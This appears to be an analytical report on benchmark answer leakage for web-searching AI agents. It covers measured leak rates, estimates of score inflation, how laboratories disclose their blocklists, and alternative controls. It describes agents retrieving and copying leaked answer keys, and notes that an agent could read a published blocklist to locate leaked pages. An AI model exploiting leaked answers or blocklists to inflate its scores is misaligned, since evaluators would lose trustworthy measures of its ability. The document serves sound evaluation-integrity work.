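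The ablations can't show how much of the remaining gain came from leaked questions on other sites, so the 3.4% is probably too low for leaks overall. It could be a little too high for leaks on Hugging Face, because the program checked only addresses. Wang and colleagues point out that a repository with the right name might hold the questions without the answers.

### Six medical tests

Wang and colleagues read what the agent retrieved, which makes their leak counts more informative. Their main agent, Tongyi Deep Research, had no filter and retrieved a leaked answer on 507 of the 2,089 MedMCQA questions, nearly a quarter. It did so on a much smaller share of the questions in the other five test sets.

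Their best-known result is that contamination can inflate scores by up to 4% on 149 biology and chemistry questions from Humanity's Last Exam. They don't show the calculation, but the figure matches the difference between two of the agent's scores. The agent scored 24.8% on all 149 questions (37 right) and 20.8% on the 77 questions for which its searches returned no suspicious address (16 right), a difference of 4.05 points.

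Leaked answers can't explain a gap that large. The agent retrieved only three leaked answers, and it got all three of those questions right. If it would have failed all three without the leaks, its score would have been 34 out of 149, or 22.8%, so leaked answers inflated the score by at most 2 points. The rest of the gap comes mainly from 66 questions for which a search returned a suspicious address and nothing worse. The agent got 27% of those right, compared with 21% of the 77 unflagged questions. With so few questions, that difference could easily be due to chance.

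The subtraction also relies on the assumption, stated by Wang and colleagues, that the questions in the two groups are about equally difficult. Applying the subtraction to all six tests suggests that the groups differ in difficulty. In the table, the fourth column is the overall score minus the score on questions with no suspicious address. The last column repeats the subtraction but excludes only the questions with a leaked answer.

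| Test | Questions | With a leaked answer | Inflation, setting aside all flagged questions | Inflation, setting aside leaked answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 1,273 | 34 | −1.5 points | 0.2 points |
| MMLU (medical) | 544 | 42 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| MedMCQA | 2,089 | 507 | −2.9 | 2.5 |
| MedXpertQA | 2,450 | 23 | 3.0 | 0.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (149 questions) | 149 | 3 | 4.1 | 1.5 |
| Medbullets | 298 | 9 | 1.8 | 0.4 |

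Suspicious addresses probably turn up more often on hard questions because the agent searches longer. This is a more likely explanation for the MedQA and MedMCQA figures in the fourth column than the literal reading, which is that contamination lowered the agent's scores.

The last column is more believable, and its largest effect is on MedMCQA rather than Humanity's Last Exam. But it still estimates how the agent would have done on the leaked questions from its score on the others. On MedMCQA, the agent got 94.9% of the leaked questions right and 84.7% of the rest, a gap of 10.2 points. Leaked questions made up 24.3% of the test, so this method puts the inflation at 2.5 points. With web search off, the agent scored only 72.5% on the test. If it would have scored the same on the leaked questions without the leaks, the inflation was 5.4 points. Only a re-run with the leaks blocked could show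 which estimate is closer.

Wang and colleagues also used a survival model to estimate how a leaked answer changes the agent's chance of reaching the right answer on any given turn. The chance was 2.2 to 8.9 times as high after a leak, depending on the test. This is good evidence that leaked answers help, but the ratio measures how quickly the agent reaches the right answer and can't be converted into a change in score.

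Exposure also varies widely between agents on the same test. On MedQA, Tongyi Deep Research retrieved leaked answers for 2.7% of all questions. On the first 100 questions, the rate was 60% for Gemini, 9% for Step Deep Research and zero for Valyu, which seems to search a restricted set of sources such as PubMed. Valyu often retrieved leaked answers on 100 questions from PubMedQA, which are based on PubMed abstracts. The paper's appendix lists 65 leaks for that test, but the main text gives a rate of 78%. One agent's exposure rate is therefore a poor guide to another's, especially if they use different search services.

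### Five agents with the leaks closed

Pang and colleagues measured leakage in five open-weight agents and models that do well on BrowseComp. They ran each one without safeguards, identified the leaked runs, and compared accuracy on those questions with and without their web filter and file restrictions. Leak rates ranged from 2.1% to 11.2%, and overall scores fell by 0.1 to 5.1 points.

The published results are percentages only, but most correspond to a whole number of BrowseComp's 1,266 questions. The counts below are reconstructed from those percentages, so a few may be off by one.

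| Agent or model | Leak rate | Leaked questions | Right without the filter | Right with the filter | Published drop in overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2.1% | 27 | 21 | 14 | 0.5 points |
| Apodex-mini | 3.3% | 42 | 34 | 32 | 0.1 |
| BigBang-V1 | 4.8% | 61 | 53 | 46 | 0.6 |
| XYZ-Aquila-mini | 9.3% | 119 | 106 | 74 | 2.7 |
| Agents-A1 | 11.2% | 142 | 130 | 66 | 5.1 |

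For Agents-A1, accuracy on the leaked questions fell from 91.6% to 46.5%, a loss of 45.1 points. Multiplying that loss by the leak rate of 11.2% gives an overall drop of 5.05 points, in line with the published figure. The agent gave 64 fewer correct answers across the 1,266 questions. The same calculation is about as accurate for the other agents except XYZ-Aquila-mini, for which it gives 2.5 points and the paper reports 2.7.

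That close match suggests that Pang and colleagues re-ran only the leaked questions and kept the first result for the others. If so, the "real accuracy" in their table isn't quite what a fully filtered run would score, because it leaves out any harm the filter would do on the other questions, for example by blocking a good source.

The leak rate has two definitions. In the table's caption, it is the share of runs that attempted to access material related to the benchmark. In the text, a run counts as a leak only if the language model also finds the question in the returned content. Neither definition requires the agent to have seen the answer. The choice of definition doesn't affect the estimated inflation, because the leak rate and the lost accuracy refer to the same runs. However, the ambiguity makes it unsafe to compare the 11.2% with the 3.4% from Han and colleagues or the 24% for MedMCQA.

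#### Were the leaked questions harder?

Comparing leaked questions with unleaked ones would have underestimated how much the leaks inflated Agents-A1's score, giving 3.6 points instead of the 5.1 found by closing the leaks. Its leaked questions were harder than average. With the filter on, it got 46.5% of them right, while it had scored about 60% on the rest of the test.

For Apodex-mini, the same comparison would have overestimated the loss. The model got 76% of its leaked questions right with the filter on and about 64% of the others, so the estimate would have been 0.6 points, when the measured loss was under 0.2. The method can be wrong in either direction, and the last column of the medical table has the same weakness.

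#### How much is luck?

An agent may answer a question correctly in one run and fail it in the next, even if nothing has changed. Apodex-mini went from 34 right to 32. If it had a 75% chance of answering each of the 42 questions correctly, two runs would typically differ by about four correct answers by chance, so its drop of 0.1 points is indistinguishable from zero. The falls of seven questions for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and BigBang-V1 are at most weak evidence of a real decline. Agents-A1 fell by 64 questions, whereas a similar calculation gives a typical difference of about eight.

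Repeating only the leaked questions, both with and without the filter, reduces the effect of luck and is usually a better way to measure a small effect than running the whole test once each way. Suppose an agent always gets the same result on nine tenths of BrowseComp and has an even chance of answering each remaining question correctly. Two full runs under identical conditions would typically differ by about eight questions, or 0.6 points, which is more than the inflation measured for three of the five agents.

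*Success Is Not Self-Explanatory* (2026) proposes a different control. Its benchmark, AcquaBench, gives the agent a correct value in one condition and a matched incorrect value in another, and compares both with a clean run. If the agent's results follow whichever value it received, it is copying. Each question serves as its own control, so the comparison doesn't depend on different questions being equally hard. The method measures how much a supplied answer changes the agent's results, but an evaluator would still need the leak rate from ordinary runs to estimate score inflation.

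### What got past Anthropic's blocklist

All the rates so far come from agents with no filter or one that the researchers added afterwards. Anthropic's corrections to the Claude Opus 4.6 system card give one of the few published counts from runs that already had a blocklist.

Anthropic's improved pipeline flagged 11 of BrowseComp's 1,266 problems (0.87%) in the multi-agent test. Eight of them were still correct on the re-run, and the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. That is a drop from 1,099 correct answers to 1,096, which is consistent with all 11 having been correct the first time.

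| Treatment of the 11 problems | Correct | Score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave them as correct | 1,099 | 86.81% | none |
| Run them again with the leaks removed | 1,096 | 86.57% | 0.24 points |
| Mark them all wrong | 1,088 | 85.94% | 0.87 points |

The formula multiplies 0.87% by the fall from 100% to 73%, which gives the same 0.24 points. Marking all 11 wrong would have lowered the score by more than three times as much.

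Luck also affects this estimate. The agents had apparently got all 11 problems right the first time, so luck could only lower their score on the second attempt. Agents that are right about 87% of the time would be expected to miss one or two of 11 ordinary problems even without leaks, so some of the three failures may have had other causes. With only 11 problems, the agents' true accuracy without the leaks could be anywhere from about 39% to 94%, which puts the inflation between 0.05 and 0.53 points.

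The true residual leakage rate may also be higher than 0.87%. That figure omits any leak the improved pipeline missed, and apparently any leak on a problem the agents still got wrong.

For the best single-agent result, Anthropic marked 3 leaked answers wrong without a re-run, and the score fell from 83.97% to 83.73%. This is the same 0.24-point drop that the changelog shows for the result with 11 leaks, so the leak rate can't be worked out from the change in score alone.

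### Other residual rates from 2026

The same system card has a partial count for Humanity's Last Exam. In February, Anthropic added 3 leaks to those that the first review had confirmed, which lowered the score from 53.1% to 53.0%. These 3 leaks are 0.12% of the test, but the card doesn't include the number from the first review, so the full residual rate is unknown.

For Claude Opus 5 in July, Anthropic's account of the tests doesn't give the number of leaks on Humanity's Last Exam or BrowseComp. Pang and colleagues conclude that their safeguards "virtually eliminate" leakage, but they don't publish a leak rate with the safeguards on, and the leak-rate column is blank for their own agent, Glasseeker-9B. PaperBench's rate of 1.5% of runs isn't comparable, because its harness didn't block the prohibited sources.

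The best available figure for what gets past a maintained blocklist on a public search test is 0.87%. It comes only from Anthropic's agents and blocklist. An evaluator with a new list would probably see a higher figure, because Anthropic had been adding to its list as leaks were discovered.

### When a fraction of a point matters

The choice of questions alone gives a BrowseComp score near 87% a margin of error of about 1.9 points either way. A correction of 0.24 points is much smaller than that, so it is trivial for someone who wants to know roughly how good an agent is.

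Leaks bias the score upward, so averaging many runs reduces the random error but not the inflation. On a test that many developers run repeatedly and report to a tenth of a point, a small bias can be larger than the score differences that people treat as meaningful.

Leaks distort a comparison between two agents only if they inflate one score more than the other. The five agents in Pang and colleagues' study had leak rates that differed by a factor of five on the same test, so evaluators can't assume that leaks cancel out. Without safeguards, Agents-A1 scored 63.4%, ahead of Glasseeker-9B's 61.6%. With the leaks closed, it scored 58.3% and fell behind. Pang and colleagues built Glasseeker-9B, so they had an interest in that result, but Agents-A1's loss of 64 questions is far too large to be due to chance.

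Han and colleagues argue that a 1% change can alter the ranking on Humanity's Last Exam, and mention that OpenAI's o3 led o4-mini by only 2.2 points. The half-point change they found wouldn't have reversed that lead, but it could reverse a narrower one, particularly if one agent's fetch tool can read Hugging Face and the other's can't.

In the Claude Opus 5 results on BrowseComp, Anthropic's team of ten agents scored 93.6%, 3.1 points above the best single agent. To explain that gap, leaks would have to account for about 39 more correct answers in the team's runs than in the single agent's. Another arrangement, in which a lead agent creates helpers as it needs them, scored 2.8 points above the single agent and 0.3 points below the team. That 0.3-point gap is about four questions, so four undetected leaks could decide which multi-agent system comes first.

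## How laboratories report filtering and leakage

A reader can allow for undetected leaks only if the developer explains how it filtered the web and what its reviewers found. Developers put this information in system cards, technical reports and launch pages. Within one document, they may describe the filter fully for one test and not mention it for the next.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic disclose

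OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) discussed the problem six months before Han and colleagues named it. The card describes a ChatGPT agent that does research on the web, and many of its tests measured dangerous abilities such as hacking. OpenAI warned that answer keys, grading rubrics and hints in online discussions could all raise the agent's score. Some of the tests had never been published, so leaks were not a concern for those. For the others, OpenAI was working on blocking sites with answers and on classifiers to measure how much browsing had affected the results. The section on contamination doesn't include a blocklist or a count of leaks, and it doesn't make clear whether OpenAI blocked any sites during the tests.

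OpenAI found some hacking runs hard to classify. An agent might come across part of a published solution without looking for one, or look for a solution and find one to a different challenge, which OpenAI thought should not count as contamination. OpenAI therefore included the contaminated attempts in its most generous estimate of the agent's hacking ability, and even then no model reached its threshold for high risk. This is sensible in a test for danger because leaks normally raise a score, so the true score should be below the threshold too. On a benchmark that a developer uses to advertise a model, counting leaked answers as correct would favour the developer.

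The table compares that card with two of Anthropic's from 2026. "Not stated" means only that the developer doesn't mention the point in its account of that test.

| Result | Filter mentioned | List published | Tools covered | Transcripts reviewed | Scoring of confirmed leaks | Count or corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, deep research, risk tests (February 2025) | Yes, as work in progress | No | Not stated | Method not stated | Included in the most generous hacking estimate | No |
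| Anthropic, Opus 4.6, Humanity's Last Exam (February 2026) | Yes | Yes | Search and fetch | All, by a model; people checked those it flagged | Wrong | Yes, for 3 leaks found later |
| Anthropic, Opus 4.6, BrowseComp (corrected March 2026) | Only in the changelog | No | Not stated | Yes, by an automated pipeline | Wrong for the single agent; questions re-run for the multi-agent system | Yes, both |
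| Anthropic, Opus 5, Humanity's Last Exam (July 2026) | Yes | Yes | Search and fetch | All, by a model | Wrong | No |
| Anthropic, Opus 5, BrowseComp (July 2026) | Only in an appendix | Yes | Search results and fetched pages | Yes, by a model and an automated pipeline, at least for the multi-agent comparison | Wrong | No |
| Anthropic, Opus 5, DeepSearchQA and DRACO (July 2026) | Not stated | No | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | No |

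An evaluation may have used a filter even if the laboratory's report doesn't mention one, as the BrowseComp row for Opus 4.6 shows. Anthropic's section on that test describes the agent's tools and token limits but no blocklist. Anthropic mentioned one only in the March changelog, where it reported "updating the blacklist" before re-running some of the questions, so a list evidently existed already.

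The same caution applies to DeepSearchQA and DRACO. DeepSearchQA has 900 questions that each require a complete list of answers. DRACO has 100 research tasks, and a model grades the agent's reports against rubrics written by experts. An agent that found a rubric online would know what its report had to contain, so a reader would want to know whether Anthropic blocked access to the rubrics.

Details can also be hard to find. The BrowseComp filter appears only in an appendix near the end of the 194-page Opus 5 card. The scan for leaked answers appears in the notes on the multi-agent tests. Those notes also cover some single-agent runs, but those runs used a pre-release configuration. Anthropic doesn't state whether it also scanned the runs behind the main single-agent scores, which appear in an earlier section.

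OpenAI's card is nearly two years old and may not reflect what the company does now. Google DeepMind, xAI, Meta, Moonshot and DeepSeek write their own cards and reports, and their practices can't be inferred from OpenAI's or Anthropic's. Anyone who relies on one of their scores should look for the same details in the document that reported it.

### How Anthropic's reporting changed

The November 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5 had two appendices, which contained a grading prompt and a tool description but no blocklist. The February 2026 card for Opus 4.6 included the blocklist for Humanity's Last Exam, and the July card for Opus 5 added the one for BrowseComp and the rule that blocks any page naming that test. The September card for Fable 5.1 had only one blocklist again, but it also had no BrowseComp section.

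The lists change so often that a reader can't assume one model's list applies to the next. Anthropic announced its latest models on 9 November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Someone judging a search score for Fable 5.2 should look for the filter in that model's own documents instead of relying on September's.

The changelog of the Opus 4.6 card is a good model for reporting corrections. For each one, Anthropic gave the date, the old and new scores, the number of newly found leaks and the reason, so anyone who had quoted the old score could see that it was out of date. Anthropic also disclosed that it had rechecked only the best single-agent configuration on BrowseComp.

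A changelog without leak corrections is harder to interpret. In April, the day after releasing the card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic corrected some model names, a misattributed quote and findings from another organisation, but no search scores. The scores may have needed no correction, or nobody may have rechecked them. A dated one-line entry such as "rechecked, no new leaks" would resolve the ambiguity.

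By July, Anthropic was publishing more about its filters but less about what got past them. The July card includes the whole filter but no leak count, so readers can't estimate how much leaks affected the BrowseComp score, as they can with the corrected February card.

Anthropic's terms vary too. In the February card, it called the problem "contamination" in the section on Humanity's Last Exam, and "cheating" and "unintended solutions" in the changelog. In July it used the term "answer leakage". A pipeline built to detect cheating might flag things other than leaked answers, and might not flag an answer the agent found by accident. Without a definition, a reader can't be sure that two counts measure the same thing.

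### A leaderboard with live search

OpenRouter, a company that gives software developers access to many firms' models, runs Humanity's Last Exam as a test of search services. In OpenRouter's *HLE*, a leaderboard page with a snapshot from 21 November 2026, the model stays the same while the search service and the search budget vary. The model reads only excerpts from search results and can't open pages or run code. These are the scores for Claude Opus 5:

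| Search service | 1-turn budget | 5-turn budget | 25-turn budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 75.3% | 71.7% | 77.4% |
| Exa | 68.5% | 71.4% | 74.2% |
| Parallel | 60.1% | 65.0% | 68.6% |

OpenRouter documents many parts of the test, including the grading model, the cost per question and the number of questions behind the leading scores. It doesn't mention a blocklist or the risk that models could find the answers through search. It warns that models may have memorised the public questions, but argues that differences between search services are still informative because the model is the same throughout.

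That argument works for memorised answers, which the model has whichever search service it uses, but not for answers found during the test, because one service may return copies of the exam that another leaves out. Perplexity has the highest score at every budget, and Han and colleagues found that its agents retrieved Hugging Face copies for about 3% of these questions in 2025. Limiting the model to excerpts doesn't remove the risk, since an excerpt can contain the answer.

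Even so, leaks are unlikely to explain the whole gap. With a 1-turn budget, Perplexity is 15 points ahead of Parallel. To explain all 15 points, leaks would have to supply answers to at least 15% of the questions, about five times the rate Han and colleagues found.

Chance also affects the scores. Perplexity's 77.4% comes from only 84 questions, and its 95% confidence range of 67.4% to 85.0% includes Parallel's best result, 68.6% on 595 questions. Perplexity also scored lower with a 5-turn budget than with one turn, which is more likely to be due to chance than to a harmful effect of searching. OpenRouter treats gaps with overlapping ranges as unresolved, which is the right way to read most of the table.

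### When two scores can be compared

The same model's score on the same exam varies by 17 points in OpenRouter's table, so a difference between two published scores may have little to do with the models. Anthropic's own results on Humanity's Last Exam show how many settings can change within five months:

| Setting | Opus 4.6, February | Opus 5, July |
|---|---|---|
| Blocklist | 27 patterns | 54 patterns |
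| Token limit | 3 million, with earlier text summarised along the way | 1 million, with no summarising |
| Model that graded the answers | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Model that reviewed the transcripts | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |

The longer blocklist and the newer reviewer would tend to lower the July score if they stopped or caught more leaks. The smaller token limit might also lower it, and the new grader could raise or lower it. In the July card, Anthropic charts Opus 5 against earlier Claude models on this test but doesn't state whether it re-ran the earlier models with the July blocklist.

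Anthropic replaced the original grading model for the DRACO benchmark because it was no longer available. It warns that the choice of grader alone can shift scores by 10 to 25 points, although the ranking of the agents stays the same.

The date of the run matters even if the blocklist stays the same. Anthropic's July list for Humanity's Last Exam includes two arXiv papers whose identification numbers date from April and May 2026. Neither was online in February, so an evaluator who used the February list in July would have let both through.

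Comparisons between developers are even less reliable. For the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic generally took other developers' scores from their published results or public leaderboards. In the Opus 4.6 card, one DeepSearchQA chart combines Claude scores from Anthropic's own harness with Gemini and GPT scores from Kaggle, an independent platform. The scores in such a chart can come from runs with different filters.

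A large gap between two reported scores can still be informative when one developer doesn't mention filtering. Pang and colleagues found that leaks added between 0.1 and 5.1 points to the BrowseComp scores of five unfiltered agents. Suppose one developer reports 84% with a documented filter, and another reports 87% without mentioning filtering. If the second agent had no filter and its leaks fell within that range, its true score could be anywhere from about 82% to 87%, so it might be better or worse than the first. If it led by ten points, it would probably still be ahead without the leaks. This is only a rough guide, since an agent that is better at finding answer keys could gain more than those five did.

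For a closer comparison, one evaluator has to run both agents with the same search service, tools, filter and grader. Running them on each question at about the same time also helps, so that a new leak or a change in the search service affects both.

### Whether to publish the list

Another evaluator who has the blocklist and its matching rule can repeat the test under the same filter. Outsiders can also find mistakes, such as the pattern for `hf.co` that also blocks `hf.com`. They can find gaps too, such as the absence of Chegg from a list that someone might borrow for a medical test. Developers can use the list to keep the same pages out of their training data.

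A blocklist also shows where test material has appeared. In a Hacker News discussion of the Claude Fable 5 card, which Anthropic published in June, a reader pointed out that the blocklist for Humanity's Last Exam included a link to Hacker News. An agent could notice such a link just as easily.

An agent could read the list during a test. None of the 54 patterns on the July list for Humanity's Last Exam covers Anthropic's website, where the card is stored. An agent running under that list would gain little from opening the card, because the harness would block the listed pages. An agent with a shorter list, or none, could use the card to find those pages. Evaluators can address this risk by blocking any document that prints a blocklist for the test they are running. Models may also learn the list in training. Anthropic gives May 2026 as Opus 5's knowledge cutoff, three months after it published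 the first list.

For public tests like Humanity's Last Exam and BrowseComp, publishing the blocklist seems better than keeping it secret. Most entries probably come from earlier leaks, in which case agents were already finding those pages through search engines. Keeping the list secret would leave the pages online and make it harder for other evaluators to block them. Publishing is riskier for a private test, because a single entry might reveal the only leaked copy.

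A developer who doesn't want to publish everything has several other options:

- **Publish only the broad entries.** The developer can list whole sites and name fragments, give the matching rule and the total number of patterns, and withhold the addresses of particular pages. On the July list for Humanity's Last Exam, this would hide 32 of the 54 patterns. It works less well for small personal sites, where naming the site gives away nearly as much as naming the page.
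- **Show the full list to an auditor.** The auditor could re-run a sample of questions, look for leaks and publish the rate without the addresses. Anthropic already has outside testers such as METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, assess its models for risk, so a check of this kind would not need a wholly new arrangement.
- **Publish a checksum.** This is a short code computed from a file, and changing even one character of the file almost certainly changes the code. OpenRouter provides checksums for its downloadable results. If a developer published one for its blocklist, an auditor who later received the list could confirm that it was the same file. The checksum wouldn't show whether the list was any good, or that the harness had applied it.
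- **Delay publication.** The developer can first ask websites to remove the leaked copies, then publish the list once they have had time to respond. Until then, nobody else can repeat the test with the same filter.

Sample transcripts raise the same problem on a smaller scale. OpenRouter shows a model's run on a Humanity's Last Exam question about hummingbird anatomy. The exam's makers had already published the question as an example, and OpenRouter withholds the reference answer. But the page still shows the question beside the model's answer, so others who run the exam should block that page.

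### A reporting template

With the ten items below, a reader can judge a filtered score and another evaluator can see what to reproduce. The right-hand column shows them for Claude Opus 4.6 on Humanity's Last Exam with tools, using what Anthropic published in the model's system card.

| Item | Claude Opus 4.6, Humanity's Last Exam with tools |
|---|---|
| 1. Test and number of questions | Humanity's Last Exam, 2,500 questions |
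| 2. Agent, tools and limits | Web search, web fetch and code execution; up to 3 million tokens; maximum effort |
| 3. Search service and dates of the run | Not stated; the card is from February 2026 |
| 4. Filter: version, size and matching rule | 27 address patterns, printed in an appendix; matches any address containing a pattern, ignoring slashes and capitals |
| 5. Where the filter acts | Search and fetch tools; not stated whether code had its own internet connection |
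| 6. What counts as a leak | An answer taken from an online source that directly discusses the exam and some of its questions or answers |
| 7. Transcript review | Claude Sonnet 4.5 read all transcripts; people checked every one it flagged |
| 8. Accuracy of the review | Not stated; a later check found 3 leaks that the first had missed |
| 9. Leaks found and how they were scored | 3 in the later check, number in the first not stated; confirmed leaks scored as wrong |
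| 10. Score before and after correction | 53.1% before the later check, 53.0% after it (17 February 2026); score before the first review not stated |

Most of the gaps would be easy to fill. Anthropic presumably knows which search service it used, when it ran the test and how many leaks its first review confirmed. Measuring the accuracy of the review would take more work.

A launch page rarely has room for ten items, but one sentence can cover the main ones: "We gave the model web search and fetch with a 27-pattern blocklist on both, reviewed all transcripts, and scored confirmed leaks as wrong; full details are in the system card."

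## What filtering costs and when another control works better

Even a well-documented filter can make a score too low, because the sites that hold copies of test questions also hold evidence. An agent that can't open them may fail questions it could otherwise have answered.

### What a wide blocklist removes

Blocking a whole site can remove useful evidence along with leaked test questions. GitHub holds software manuals as well as copies of benchmarks. Preprint servers hold much of the evidence for science questions, and a study site may have the only readable notes on an obscure course. *BrowseComp-Plus*, by Chen, Ma and colleagues, collects web pages that support the answers to BrowseComp questions. In its worked example, the page with the answer is on ResearchGate, where researchers share papers. ResearchGate also has papers that print test questions. If an evaluator blocked the site for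 that reason, the agent would have to find the evidence somewhere else.

Removing supporting documents can lower accuracy even when an agent already knows the answer. In the *LiveBrowseComp* experiment that removed all of them, the model that knew the most had the largest drop. MiniMax M2.5 fell from 44.5% with no tools to 8.0% with a search tool, apparently because the remaining documents led it away from answers it would have given from memory.

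No one seems to have published a measurement of how many points a real blocklist takes off an agent's score. The *LiveBrowseComp* experiment comes closest, but a blocklist removes far less than that experiment did. Pang and colleagues measured drops with their filter, but they appear to have re-run only the leaked questions, so their results don't settle the question either.

Chen and colleagues tested a milder loss of evidence by giving GPT-5 two search tools for the same set of documents. With the better tool, the model retrieved 79% of the evidence documents and answered 70.1% of the questions correctly. With the weaker one, it retrieved 62% of them and answered 55.9% correctly. An agent's accuracy can therefore fall substantially even when it still retrieves most of the evidence.

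### Estimating the loss from blocked requests

An evaluator can estimate the loss if the harness logs every page the filter withheld, along with the question and the pattern that matched. Sampling questions is better than sampling individual requests, because an agent may request blocked pages dozens of times on a single question.

Suppose a filter withheld at least one page for 300 of 1,000 questions. Reviewers choose 100 of the 300 at random, open every page withheld for those questions, and look for pages with useful evidence and no test material. They find such pages for 12 questions, so the filter probably removed useful evidence for about 36 of the 1,000 questions.

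The agent may have answered some of those questions anyway. To find out, the evaluator re-runs the 12 questions several times with the useful pages allowed and several times with the original filter. If the agent averages nine correct answers with the pages and seven without them, the filter lowered the number of correct answers in the sample by two, which scales to about six on the full test, or 0.6 points. The estimate is rough, since a loss of two in a sample of 100 is consistent with a loss of one to about 20 on the full test.

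The log can omit some of the results the agent lost to filtering. If the search company excludes the blocked sites itself, the harness never receives those results, so the evaluator has to repeat some of the agent's queries without the exclusion to find them.

If a test's evidence pages are known, a program can make a quicker check before the first run by applying the blocklist to the pages' addresses and listing the questions that lose evidence. Questions that lose every page containing the answer are the most urgent. Evidence pages are known for BrowseComp-Plus, which has an average of 6.1 evidence documents per question, and for *LiveBrowseComp*, whose question writers recorded every page they visited.

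If a pattern blocks mostly evidence, the evaluator can replace it with patterns for single pages. If that would let too many leaks through, one of these controls may work better, alone or with a short blocklist:

| Control | What the test still measures | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Date limit on search | Searching among older pages | Later information on pages with an early date |
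| A person screens every address | Searching the live web | Leaks the reviewer doesn't recognise |
| Web switched off | Knowledge, reasoning and work with local files | Answers in local files |
| Fixed document collection | Searching within the collection | Leaks already in the collection |
| Newly written questions | Searching the live web | Copies posted after the test is published |

### Date limits

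Many forecasting tests depend on a date limit, which is meant to restrict search results to pages from before a chosen day. In these tests, the model estimates the chance of an event whose outcome the evaluator already knows, and any page written after the event could reveal the outcome.

In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) checked whether the date filters of Google and DuckDuckGo keep later information out of search results. They had a language model write 10 to 20 search queries for each of 393 Metaculus forecasting questions with known outcomes. They limited each search to pages from before the day the question opened, and collected roughly 100 pages per question from each search engine. DuckDuckGo returned usable results for 389 of the questions.

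A language model then scored each page from 0 to 4 for how much it gave away. People also scored 134 of the pages, and the model agreed with them on 76%.

| Result | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| Pages with information from after the cutoff | 33.2% | 34.5% |
| Questions with at least one page that gave a major clue or the answer | 71.0% | 81.2% |
| Questions with at least one page that gave the answer | 41.0% | 54.8% |

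Many of these leaks came from pages that had changed since they first appeared. For a question about North Korean missile launches with a cutoff in 2021, Google returned a database first published in 2017 that listed launches up to 2023. It also returned a 2016 article with a link to a story about a launch in December 2023. Other pages gave the wrong date. One was marked as last updated in 2020 but mentioned Finland joining NATO in 2023. Leaks were more common with older cutoffs because pages had had longer to change. On Google, 46% of pages contained information from after the cutoff when it was in 2021, compared with 27% when it was in 2025.

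El Lahib and colleagues measured the effect on forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25. gpt-oss-120b scored 0.24 with leak-free pages and 0.11 with pages that gave a major clue or the answer. This difference is close to a worst case, because the researchers used only questions with at least one page giving the answer (93 in total) and supplied the leaky pages without any clean ones.

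The date rule in BioStudyBench worked much better. None of the 8,071 records that the tools returned was dated after the cutoff. Li and colleagues switched off general web search, so their agents searched mainly scientific databases, whose records change less than ordinary web pages. The tools also rechecked every returned date, because a database may enter 1 January when it doesn't know the month and day. A paper from September 2026 could appear to date from January and pass a July cutoff. After each run, a program looked up every paper identifier the agent had come across, including any it cited from memory, and flagged papers first published after the cutoff.

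However, the two results measure different things. Li and colleagues counted records with a late date, which can miss early-dated records that contain the answer, while El Lahib and colleagues looked for late information in the text.

*OracleProto* (Ma, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) combined a date limit with a check of the text in search results for 300 forecasting questions. A second model checked each result's title, address, date and snippet, and removed results with information from after the cutoff. This model wasn't given the question, so it couldn't select results that favoured the right answer. In an audit, 1.37% of the remaining results still contained information from after the cutoff.

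A leak rate of 1.37% is low for a single result, but each run allowed four searches with five results each. If leaks occurred at random, about 24% of runs that used all 20 results would include at least one. The real share is probably lower because leaks tend to cluster on the same questions, and many leaks don't give the answer. The rate covers only what got through, so it doesn't measure how much permissible evidence the second model removed.

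### Screening every address by hand

In *RMA*, Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested a mathematics agent on First Proof, two sets of ten research problems whose solutions are online. Human reviewers checked every address and the page behind it before the agent could use the content, and rejected any page that contained, summarised or pointed to a known solution. Zhao and colleagues had each page reviewed rather than rely on a domain blocklist because a normally acceptable site may have one page about the problem.

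A reviewer can recognise a reworded or translated solution that a text rule would miss, and can reject one page without blocking the rest of the site. But the reviewer has to know the solution well, and some decisions require judgement. For example, First Proof's rules also excluded pages that revealed the proof strategy, and two mathematicians might disagree about whether a related paper does that.

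The main obstacle to screening pages by hand is time. If an agent opened 20 pages for each of BrowseComp's 1,266 questions and a reviewer spent one minute on each page, the screening would take about 420 hours. The agent would also have to wait for each decision. Manual screening therefore suits tests with a few dozen tasks at most.

### Switching off the web

Zhao and colleagues turned off web access for another test, Formal Conjectures, in which the agent writes proofs that the proof checker Lean can verify. The agent proved 213 of 300 statements. A valid proof needs no outside source, so the test could still measure what it was meant to. But people had already solved all 300 problems, and the model may have seen some of the solutions in training.

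Switching off the web doesn't remove answers stored on the agent's own computer. The coding evaluation in *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* ran without web retrieval and also prohibited two commands that display a project's history, since the history might include the fix. Some agents couldn't be configured to disable these commands, so the researchers searched those agents' transcripts and counted any successful run that had used one as a failure.

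### A fixed document collection

A fixed collection keeps the search task but replaces the live web with saved documents. BrowseComp-Plus has 100,195 of them, including distracting pages that Chen and colleagues found by searching Google for parts of each question. Every agent searches the same documents, so a new leak or a change to a search engine can't alter the scores. The evaluator can also check the whole collection once for test questions and delete any leaked copies.

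Building the collection took 14 student annotators more than 400 hours, and it covers only 830 of BrowseComp's 1,266 questions. The researchers dropped the rest because they couldn't gather or verify enough evidence, or found another problem with the question. The collection also leaves out videos and interactive pages.

Scores on a fixed collection depend heavily on the search tool. GPT-5 scored 55.9% with one tool on the collection and 70.1% with the other, compared with 59.9% using Google search. Scores on the collection are useful for comparing agents that use the same tool, but they don't predict how an agent would do on the live web.

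### Newly written questions

Each of the 335 questions in *LiveBrowseComp* depends on a fact published in the 90 days before the researchers built the test. The question writers avoided major news, which models may learn about quickly through later training. Without tools, every model scored below 2%.

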